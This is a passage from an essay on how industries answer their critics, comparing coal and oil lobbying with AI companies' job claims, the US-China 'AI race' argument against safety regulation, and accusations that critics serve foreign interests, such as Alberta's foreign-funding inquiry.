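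Miners had also chosen their own representative, the United Mine Workers of America. In 1921 about 10,000 of them marched in southern West Virginia in support of the union and fought a private army at Blair Mountain until federal troops arrived. Two coal companies later held permits to blast the top off the mountain. By 2012 the union represented about a quarter of the state's miners, according to *Can Green-Blue Cooperation Save Central Appalachian Mountains?* (Cook, 2015). Mining jobs had risen over the previous decade, from 16,046 to 22,334, while union membership fell. So in Friends of Coal's early years, a trade group was speaking for a growing number of miners who had no union.

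### The "war on coal"

The eastern Kentucky coalfield quickly lost nearly 10,000 jobs after 2010, and politicians and lobby groups blamed President Barack Obama's "war on coal". Senator Mitch McConnell wrote that coal "keeps the lights on, the kids clothed and the family fed", and he proposed a bill to restrict the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) power over water and carbon emissions. *When disinformation makes sense* (Biesel, 2021) describes a rally where a lobby group led thousands of people in chanting "Damn the EPA!"

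The slogan had some basis. Obama did want the country to burn less coal. Hillary Clinton, campaigning to succeed him in 2016, said that her policies would put "a lot of coal miners and coal companies out of business". She was introducing a plan to help those miners, but she had grouped them with the companies, as her opponents often did.

Regulation was nevertheless a minor cause of the decline. *Adaptation, Culture, and the Energy Transition in American Coal Country* (Carley, Evans and Konisky, 2018) reports that American coal mining jobs fell from about 170,500 in January 1985 to 50,000 in January 2017. Mechanisation caused much of the early loss. Later, cheap natural gas from shale undercut coal, demand for electricity stopped growing, and wind and solar power became cheaper. One analysis the paper cites attributed only about 3.5% of a 33% fall in coal production to recent environmental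 rules. Obama's main rule on carbon from existing power plants cannot explain the Kentucky layoffs of 2012, because his administration did not propose it until 2014 and the Supreme Court blocked it before it took effect.

Older rules did more harm in some places. After Congress limited sulphur pollution in 1990, more than 1,000 mines producing high-sulphur coal closed. Perdue and Pavela point out that the same limits made low-sulphur coal from Appalachia more attractive to power companies. A single law can therefore hurt some miners and help others, which makes it hard for anyone to speak for "coal country" as a whole.

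Perdue and Pavela also tested the claim that coal makes places better off. They compared each of West Virginia's 55 counties with itself over time, from 1997 to 2009, so lasting differences between counties, such as mountains, cannot explain the result. Poverty and unemployment were lower where there was no mining. The wider research is more mixed. In an earlier review of 301 findings, mining areas more often had higher incomes than other places, but also more poverty and unemployment, probably because modern mines pay well but employ few people. A defender who says mining jobs are good jobs and a critic who says mining counties are often poor can therefore both be right.

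Biesel interviewed 21 people in and around two Kentucky counties in 2013 and 2014 to learn why the slogan made sense to people who had suffered under the industry. A woman she calls Hope, whose husband was a miner and whose son had just lost his mining job, compared mining to military service and called the policies "a slap in the face". But she also said she would accept other work for the area if somebody offered it. Another woman, Sheryl, supported coal and condemned the war on it, yet said, "my daddy never wanted to crawl under that mountain".

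Some of these families had safety criticisms of their own. Milly's husband worked in a mine without ventilation and felt pressure to falsify its air-quality reports. "Every shift I lie," he told her. He later died of lung disease from the dust. The last union mine in Harlan County had closed in 1997, and a lawyer who represented whistleblowers told Biesel that few miners used their legal protections because they needed the work. When politicians speaking for miners attacked federal "overreach," they included the mine-safety rules that protected those miners.

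Biesel could not formally interview any working miners, and several refused because they feared for their jobs. Her study therefore lacks the people who could best say whether the slogan represented them. Carley and colleagues held two focus groups with 25 people in West Virginia in 2016, and most participants regarded coal's decline as permanent. However, one group was a class of laid-off miners who were retraining and so had already decided to look for other work. Carley and colleagues argue that promises to bring the jobs back harm these towns by discouraging people from making other plans.

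### How Canadian oil became "ours"

Surveys by the Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers (CAPP), the oil industry's main lobby group, found that oil workers were reluctant to defend the industry in public, a problem Friends of Coal did not seem to have. A CAPP executive said supporters felt that standing up for the oil sands "was like smoking" because of the social stigma. In 2013 the oil company Cenovus gave its staff T-shirts, hats and a package of facts to use in conversations with friends. The next year CAPP launched Canada's Energy Citizens to encourage quiet supporters to speak up.

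Gunster, Neubauer and colleagues, in *Our Oil*, call the resulting message extractive populism. It presents the oil industry as something that belongs to ordinary people, is under attack from elites, and must be defended by an organised public. The study counted the likes, shares and comments on the 2016 Facebook posts of seven pro-oil pages. The pages of Cenovus and the pipeline company Enbridge together drew less than 1% of the total, while four pages written in the voice of citizens or workers drew nearly 99%. This suggests why a company might prefer not to speak in its own name.

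Gunster and colleagues then read all 2,165 posts from those four pages and assigned each a main frame. Two people who coded the same sample of posts agreed closely. The most common frame presented oil as a public good for Canada, and the second most common attacked the industry's opponents. Together they made up about 39% of posts and 43% of engagement.

The posts presented oil as "ours" by tying it to household life and national pride. More than 15,000 people shared a picture of an oil pump in front of snow-capped mountains with the text "Share if Canadian oil put food on your table". Other posts linked oil to the Olympics and to national holidays. Gunster and colleagues call this "symbolic nationalization", in which private companies appear as if the public owned them, even though the industry had fought governments' attempts to take a larger share of its revenue for the public.

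Posts defending Canada's oil industry cast environmentalists as enemies of working families. One page posted a photograph of smiling Greenpeace staff under the claim that they were being "paid good money" to spread misinformation while hurting Canadian families. Oil Respect, a campaign by drilling contractors, filled its page with stories of unemployed workers and blamed carbon taxes and delayed pipelines for their troubles. Oil prices had crashed in late 2014, and Gunster and colleagues say the posts left out the industry's cycle of boom and bust and the companies' own decisions to lay people off. Some posts described opponents as "paid protesters" for American foundations, a charge that Alberta's government later took up in a public inquiry.

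Many Indigenous communities on the west coast opposed new pipelines, and it would have been hard to present them as foreign. The two pages run by industry associations rarely posted about Indigenous people (fewer than ten of more than 1,200 posts). The other two, run by supporters who said they were independent, featured Indigenous leaders who favoured oil.

Likes and shares do not show how many people changed their minds, and they leave out people who disagreed silently. But Gunster and colleagues warn against dismissing the pages as "astroturf", a fake grassroots movement. They prefer the sociologist Edward Walker's term "subsidized publics", for people who already hold a view and get an industry's help to organise and amplify it. Eaton and Enoch's interviews in Saskatchewan for *The Oil Industry Is Us* support this. In 2016 they spoke to 25 people from three oil-producing areas. One volunteer,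 a former oil company administrator, told them, "there's no such thing as 'big oil.' It's all of our friends and neighbours". Local companies had paid for much of community life, and their staff coached children's sports and joined the fire brigade. Some residents who identified with the industry also had serious grievances against it.

### Data centres and the promise of jobs

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have brought the jobs argument to places with no history of depending on the industry. In 2026 President Trump wrote that the only reason for a community not to want them was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Communities that accepted them, he said, would have "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", as quoted in TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. The promise of lower taxes and jobs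 is a trade-off argument that people can check, but calling communities "backwards" presents refusal as a defect in the people who refuse.

The coal and oil campaigns flattered locals and blamed outsiders, but the critics of data centres are often locals. Critics won nearly all of the local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. No town has three generations of data-centre workers, so developers have little community economic identity to draw on. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promoted data centres, but by September, TechRadar reports, he was saying that they "got the backlash they deserve".

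The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, commissioned the consultants PwC to count the jobs that data centres support. PwC put the total at 4.7 million in the United States in 2023. About 600,000 of those were in the industry itself. The rest were at suppliers, or in shops and other businesses where all these workers spend their wages. Counts of this kind are standard, but they do not subtract the jobs that the same people would have had without the data centres.

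Virginia has more data centres than any other state. According to a detailed assessment that its legislature's audit commission published in December 2024, a typical building takes 12 to 18 months to construct and employs about 1,500 people on site at the peak. Once it opens, about 50 people work there full-time, roughly half of them contractors. The commission credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in the state, including indirect ones, and found that most of the economic benefit came from construction. Trump's "jobs all over the place" is therefore a fair description of the construction phase but a poor description of a data centre in operation.

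Tax revenue is the stronger argument for many towns. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry supplied anywhere from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. But states give up a lot of tax revenue to attract these projects. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost it $928 million in the 2023 financial year, and Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year. A county can therefore gain while taxpayers elsewhere in the state do not.

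Neighbours may also pay through their electricity bills. The Virginia commission found that data centres were then paying their share of grid costs, but estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because utilities would have to build power plants and lines. It also found that most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The effects on residents elsewhere may differ, since they depend largely on the climate, the cooling system and the terms the utility negotiates.

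Construction unions generally side with the developers. Their members pour the concrete and wire the buildings, and the unions bargain for agreements that commit a developer to union wages and apprenticeships. Like tobacco growers, they share a real interest with the industry, though companies also cultivate the relationship. In 2025 Google announced funding for a training body run jointly by the electricians' union and employers, with a plan to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices.

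These unions have a good reply to the complaint that construction jobs are temporary. An electrician's career is a series of temporary jobs, and a steady supply of large projects is as close to permanent work as the trade offers. The reply is less useful to the town where a project is built, which still has the building after the electricians have moved on.

The two interests conflicted in Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone land for a large data centre. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled within weeks and allowed the project, which would serve OpenAI and Oracle. Its backers promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs and about 450 permanent ones. Supporters who said they were speaking for workers could cite the construction jobs. The residents who objected were mostly worried about farmland, water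 and power, and some of them were presumably workers too.

### An industry that says it will replace workers

Coal companies also replaced workers with machines, as the West Virginia figures show, but they did not advertise it the way AI companies often do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Mechanize, a start-up founded that spring, said its goal was the full automation of all work. Artisan, which sells automated sales staff, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans", though its chief executive later said he did not mean it literally.

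Defenders of AI who accuse critics of threatening jobs therefore have to account for forecasts of job losses from people in their own industry. Some dispute the forecasts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and he argues that AI will change jobs more than it destroys them. Others accept that many jobs will go and promise greater wealth in return. This is also a trade-off argument, but today's workers would bear the losses, so people who make it cannot easily claim to speak for them.

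Workers have also organised against AI themselves. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human in large self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Nobody can plausibly call these unions hostile to workers, whereas in coal country the industry's defenders could present its best-known critics, environmental groups and federal officials, as outsiders.

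Critics who speak for workers have to meet the same standard of evidence as the industry. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report saying that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His staff produced the figure by asking ChatGPT which jobs AI could do, so it reflects a chatbot's judgement of the tasks and is weak evidence of what employers will decide. Better evidence from that year was mixed. Economists at Stanford, using payroll records, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true if the early losses were concentrated among young people in a few occupations.

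That December Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to protect workers from automation. The moratorium would immediately take work from electricians and builders to spare office workers losses of unknown size. That is a trade-off between two groups of workers, and Sanders should explain to the builders what would happen to their jobs, just as the companies should explain to the young programmers what would happen to theirs.

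## Presenting regulation as a gift to a rival nation

Some supporters of Canadian oil described the industry's opponents as paid agents of American foundations. A related reply is that the rule critics want would serve a foreign power, regardless of who pays the critics.

Indonesia has almost 100 million smokers. In 2020 it was the only country in the Asia-Pacific region that had not ratified the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which commits governments to measures such as higher taxes, health warnings and limits on advertising. To find out why, Astuti, Assunta and Freeman interviewed 14 experts, ten of them Indonesian, who had worked on tobacco control for at least five years (*Why is tobacco control progress in Indonesia stalled?*, 2020). The experts said that many politicians saw tobacco control as an "outsider" project. One academic complained that a general in power had said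 the treaty would ruin Indonesia's sovereignty. The academic could not see how a treaty meant to keep people healthy would do that.

Foreign donors did pay for some of the campaigning and research, so the complaint had a basis. But foreign companies also sold 42.5% of Indonesia's cigarettes. Philip Morris International bought the Indonesian cigarette maker Sampoerna for $5.2 billion in 2005, according to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* (Amul, Tan and van der Eijk, 2020). An objection to foreign influence over Indonesian smoking would apply to these companies too. The review also describes a billboard where tobacco companies showed the names and photographs of Indonesian health advocates and called them "enemies".

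Astuti and her co-authors interviewed nobody from the tobacco industry, so they recorded how campaigners experienced the sovereignty argument and could not measure how many people it had persuaded. The experts they interviewed also blamed corruption, a weak health ministry and the government's reliance on cigarette revenue. Some thought the campaign needed more Indonesian research because officials dismissed evidence from abroad. That objection had some merit, since most Indonesian smokers use kretek, cigarettes that contain cloves. A laboratory can test whether kretek smoke differs from other smoke, but not whether a health treaty offends national sovereignty.

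### From Silicon Valley to the Senate

The race argument holds that safety rules at home would let a rival country, usually China, take the lead in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins its history in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

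In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. He had been summoned because a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. His notes for the hearing included the argument that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones.

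Others invoked China to win funding or to justify restricting its access to technology. Companies that sell AI to the military, such as Palantir and Scale AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more. In 2021 a national commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI budget and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The next year the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 his firm, a16z, paid for a website that told Californians SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

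Transformer has a stake in this history. It discloses in the article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the export controls.

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach noted each witness's affiliation and grouped passages that expressed the same idea. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are promoting the country's values and interests by building it. Senators repeated these ideas. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

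William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators to weigh safeguards against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, which detects faked video, agreed that "something needs to be done" but warned against "the Chinese model approach", meaning state-driven regulation. He thus portrayed strict rules as Chinese in themselves, as well as helpful to China. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

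Leach finds it contradictory that the industry called AI unstoppable and also too fragile to regulate. The race argument removes the contradiction, since AI could be unstoppable worldwide while America's lead is easy to lose. Leach coded the testimony alone, set out to find ideas that favour the industry, and did not count how often each one came up. Leach also writes in one place that ten of *sixteen* participants were industry representatives. The study shows that these ideas came up, but it is weaker evidence that the senators got them from the industry.

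### What the companies asked for in 2025

The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1. David Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

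The White House then invited comments on its plan for AI. In its submission of 13 March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It objected to state laws that "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" and so weaken the economy and national security, and proposed replacing them with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. OpenAI also wanted the right to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every proposal.

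Google said in its submission that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm "misguided regulation" does to innovation and national competitiveness. It asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also supported the aim to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", and it asked the government to remove procedural obstacles to using AI. But it wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful models quickly for threats to national security, and it favoured tighter export controls.

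These are arguments about trade-offs, so anyone can ask how much a given rule would harm the country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri that quotes all three submissions, traces the argument into politics. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that May, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI the same month, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House opened its AI Action Plan, published in July, by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Democrats talk this way too. At Cruz's hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China".

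### The premises

Abiri calls the policy that results the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety oversight on the theory that each extra month of speed does more for national security than the oversight would, and they expect to write the rules later, once they have won. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules cause real delay, and if arriving first brings more security than a hasty arrival destroys. A claim about how the rival behaves deserves a line of its own, because much of the public argument concerns it. Applied to a particular rule, the race argument then has four premises:

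1. America's lead in AI matters.
2. The rule would slow American developers.
3. It would not slow Chinese developers.
4. The lost ground would cost more than the harm that the rule prevents.

Some strategists expect the country that leads in AI to gain an edge in intelligence, cyberattacks and military planning that keeps growing until no other country can catch up. Abiri replies that leads in AI disappear quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On a standard mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time.

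Both measures probably make the follower look closer than it is. A test cannot show how far apart two models are if both score near the maximum, and people who vote on answers to everyday questions seldom reach the limits of either model. A short lead can also be valuable. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

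Some researchers doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, according to Transformer. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do aim for AGI, had raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These are good reasons to doubt that Beijing is running a secret crash programme to build AGI, but a government can make dangerous military use of AI without wanting AGI.

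How much a rule slows American developers depends on the rule. A rule that paces development, such as the one Dario Amodei seemed to want in September 2026, exists to slow companies down, so the premise that regulation delays them is true by definition. A requirement to write and publish a safety plan takes some staff time at a company that spends billions on computers. A licence that a regulator must grant before each release falls somewhere in between, and the delay depends mostly on how fast the regulator works.

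Abiri collects cases in which regulation seems to have helped an industry. Britain's financial regulator lets young firms test products under supervision in a "sandbox", and the firms it accepts wait 40% less time for authorisation and raise about 15% more money. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let it charge companies fees. These cases show that a good regulator can make a licensing system much faster, but not that firms move faster with a licensing system than without one. In AI, a wait of 9.9 months would be very long. Abiri also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. By one estimate, it raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest.

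Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, argue more broadly from aviation. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and in recent years the chance has been about 1 in 29 million. Better engines and instruments contributed to this improvement along with regulation, but people clearly kept building and selling aircraft under strict rules. Regulation may still have slowed some manufacturers at times, which is all this premise requires.

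China had already restricted its own AI companies when Sacks thought it obvious that it would not. American law does not bind Chinese laboratories, but since August 2023 the Chinese government has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their algorithms and pass security assessments. Baidu, the search company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

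Baidu's case refutes the claim that Chinese companies are racing ahead without rules, but it is also among the clearest evidence that rules cause delay. The Chinese rules also differ from what American safety advocates want. They are largely about political content and apply to products for the public, not to research or military work. Beijing softened them before they took effect by dropping a licensing requirement from the draft, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage.

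Slowing American developers might also slow Chinese ones, who learn from American models and papers, since copying an advance takes less effort than making it. If they would slow too, a month's delay in the United States would shorten its lead by less than a month, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

The harm to weigh against a rule's benefits is the damage from losing the lead to an authoritarian state, multiplied by how much the rule raises the chance of losing it. People who make the race argument often describe only how terrible the loss would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the lead would do ten times as much damage as the accident a rule is meant to prevent. If the rule makes losing the lead one percentage point more likely and the accident 20 points less likely, it adds 0.1 units of expected damage and prevents 0.2, where one unit is the damage from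 the accident. If it made losing the lead five points more likely, it would add 0.5 units and do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real numbers, and supporters of rules can also fool themselves by multiplying a small chance by an enormous harm.

Abiri thinks that haste makes a country less secure at every stage. In the near term it leaves companies freer to release tools for fraud and disinformation, later it spreads knowledge useful for biological weapons, and finally it pushes developers to deploy systems they cannot control. Some rules, such as a requirement to protect models from theft, would also help a country keep its lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military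 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right that defenders need better models than attackers have, but they also need American models that do not break into other people's computers.

### Why the accusation does not follow

If all four premises are true of a bill, Congress should reject it, but it doesn't follow that the bill's supporters are serving China. They may have misjudged how much the rule would slow American companies, or they may care more than their opponents do about the harm it prevents. People can be wrong about a policy, even disastrously, without wanting the result or working for whoever gains from it.

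A defender might reply that "serving China" describes an effect, not a motive, but the phrase would then cover far too many people. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and wanted to sell more chips abroad, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted tighter controls. Chips help Chinese developers much more directly than a Californian reporting requirement does. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also had great influence on the White House's policy towards China. Nvidia's critics should still judge chip sales on their merits, not on suspicions about the people who support them.

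In practice, people make the two claims together. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Kelly's claim is partly about a Chinese campaign, and evidence could confirm that part. Abiri teaches at Peking University, and someone could hold that against him in the same way without answering any of his arguments.

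### Foreign rules as attacks on national companies

American politicians and companies also present foreign regulation as hostility to the United States. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That April the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to keep the largest platforms from shutting out competitors. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, accused the Commission of "attempting to handicap successful American businesses" while letting Chinese and European companies operate under different standards. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under a separate law on online platforms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine "an attack on all American tech platforms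 and the American people".

The Commission accused X of misleading users with blue ticks about who had been verified, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who asked for data. Rubio addressed none of this in his statement. Kaplan's claim is easier to test. By 2025 the strictest duties of the Digital Markets Act applied to seven companies, of which five were American, one was Chinese (ByteDance, which owns TikTok) and one was Dutch (Booking). Legislators did know that their size thresholds would catch mostly American companies. Andreas Schwab, who steered the law through the European Parliament, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that it should start with the biggest platforms and not add a European one just to please President Biden. His remark could reflect a wish to single out American companies, but a legislator would also say this if the biggest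 platforms were the problem and were American. As with menthol, the share of a rule's burden that falls on one group is not enough to show what the rule is for.

People who make the race argument also often cite Europe as a warning, because it has strict digital rules and few large technology companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that the rules are costly, especially for small firms, but thinks that fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets explain much more of Europe's technology gap. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and the company still operates there.

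Chinese officials use similar language about American restrictions. Xi Jinping said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. That July, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" sought technological hegemony and was "maliciously" obstructing other countries' development. China has a better case than Rubio had against the fine on X, since American export controls openly aim to hold back China's AI. But talk of "containment" can also let China avoid discussing why other governments worry about what it would do with the chips. China says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it warns against any international framework that might limit its own progress. Abiri sees the same sacrifice in this. Each government says it supports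 responsible AI but resists any limit that might bind it more than its rival.

### When safety advocates use China

Many people who worry about AI also believe that democracies must develop it faster than rival nations. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years, but also that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who did not share the country's values. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would advance quickly while denying key chips to their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case that year, warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

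This is a coherent position. Someone can think that advanced AI is dangerous in anybody's hands and even more dangerous in a dictatorship's. Export controls then look better than racing without rules, because if they slow China they give American developers time to be careful. The argument depends on the controls working, and the evidence for that is mixed. DeepSeek trained a strong model on weakened chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and Abiri thinks that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. But DeepSeek might have done even better with the best chips, so its success does not show that the controls failed. Bessent said in November 2026 that China's own chips were probably "many years behind".

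This argument has a political downside for advocates of export controls. They spend years persuading officials that the lead over China matters more than almost anything, and other people can then use the same premise against safety rules. According to Transformer, this happened when Trump took office. The new administration kept the idea of a race with China and used it to justify deregulation, and David Sacks argued that America would win if the world ran on American technology, including its chips. The rhetoric also affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

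### The talks of late 2026

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would lose the lead because of a safety rule. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again at the White House on 24 September, less than two weeks after Trump had called American advocates of a slowdown traitors. Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

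On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". SI is short for super intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. Days earlier his Commerce Department had tightened its regulation of AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. So the administration regulates AI when it thinks doing so will hurt China.

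The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", because both sides had accepted the same limit. AsiaOne cites only Bessent for the agreement. Even so, a member of Trump's cabinet described a limit on American AI as an achievement rather than a concession to China.

Xi supports human control of AI, and Beijing may well want some safety rules. A country that is behind gains from limits on the country ahead, and Xi's speeches do not show that China would accept inspections or slow its own laboratories. But rivals can both have good reasons to want the same rule, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit nuclear missiles. The useful questions about such a deal are whether it binds both sides and whether each can check that the other complies.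 Trump and Xi will have another chance to answer them in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

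## Accusing critics of serving foreign or hidden interests

Defenders who make the race argument claim that a safety rule would help China, regardless of who supports the rule or why. Some go further and claim that the critics work for China or another, undisclosed paymaster. Alberta's government spent two years and C$3.5 million on a public inquiry into a similar accusation, that foreigners were paying for opposition to the province's oil.

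### The Alberta inquiry

Jason Kenney promised the inquiry in the 2019 election campaign that made him premier. His government claimed that environmental groups had used foreign money to defame Alberta's energy industry and "landlock" its oil, while production expanded in the Middle East and the United States. In July 2019 the government appointed Steve Allan, a forensic accountant from Calgary, to trace the money and find out whether Canadian groups that received it had spread "incomplete, misleading or false information".

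According to the National Observer, the government added C$1 million to the inquiry's original budget, extended the deadline several times and changed the terms of reference twice, and Allan said he lacked the time and resources to answer key questions. He had donated to the justice minister who appointed him, though Alberta's ethics commissioner found that the minister had not broken conflict-of-interest rules. The inquiry was investigating foreign influence on Alberta's energy debate, but it paid US$50,000 for a report from Energy In Depth, a project of an American oil and gas lobby group.

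Alan Boras, a spokesman for the inquiry, said it had no mandate to discuss the state of the climate: "It's not about the climate, it's about foreign funding." Martin Olszynski, a law professor who commented on the commissioned reports, thought the inquiry could not separate the two so easily. Worry about climate change is one explanation for why people campaign against oil, and an investigator who sets it aside will tend to settle on money as the best remaining explanation.

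Allan's final report came out in October 2021. According to the Government of Alberta's summary, he put foreign funding of Canadian-based environmental initiatives at C$1.28 billion between 2003 and 2019. That total covers environmental work of every kind. Canadian charities had reported C$925 million of it themselves, and another C$352 million stayed in the United States. Grants whose descriptions fitted "anti-Alberta resource development activity" came to C$54.1 million, about 4% of the total, or roughly C$3.2 million a year over 17 years. Allan thought the true figures were probably much higher.

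"No individual or organization, in my view, has done anything illegal," he wrote, adding that the campaigners had exercised their right to free speech. He also could not conclude that the campaigns alone had delayed or cancelled any project. The government announced the report under the headline "Foreign funding hurt Alberta's energy development". Its web page about the inquiry lists the sums as key findings but leaves out his conclusion that nobody had broken the law.

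Kenney's government was right that foreign foundations paid for some of the campaigning. It also implied that taking the money was a kind of betrayal, but its own commissioner disagreed.

American politicians have similarly accused environmental groups of being paid to serve China's interests. In 2018 two Republican committee leaders in the House of Representatives asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, which works on climate policy in both countries, whether it should register as a foreign agent. In 2026 people who objected to a data centre near their homes faced the same charge.

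### China and the data centres

In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at an energy event that the opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on the *All-In* podcast that the opposition was starting to look like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR investigation (Brumfiel, 2026), found that the idea had spread quickly among wealthy technology investors, many of whom had a direct or indirect stake in AI.

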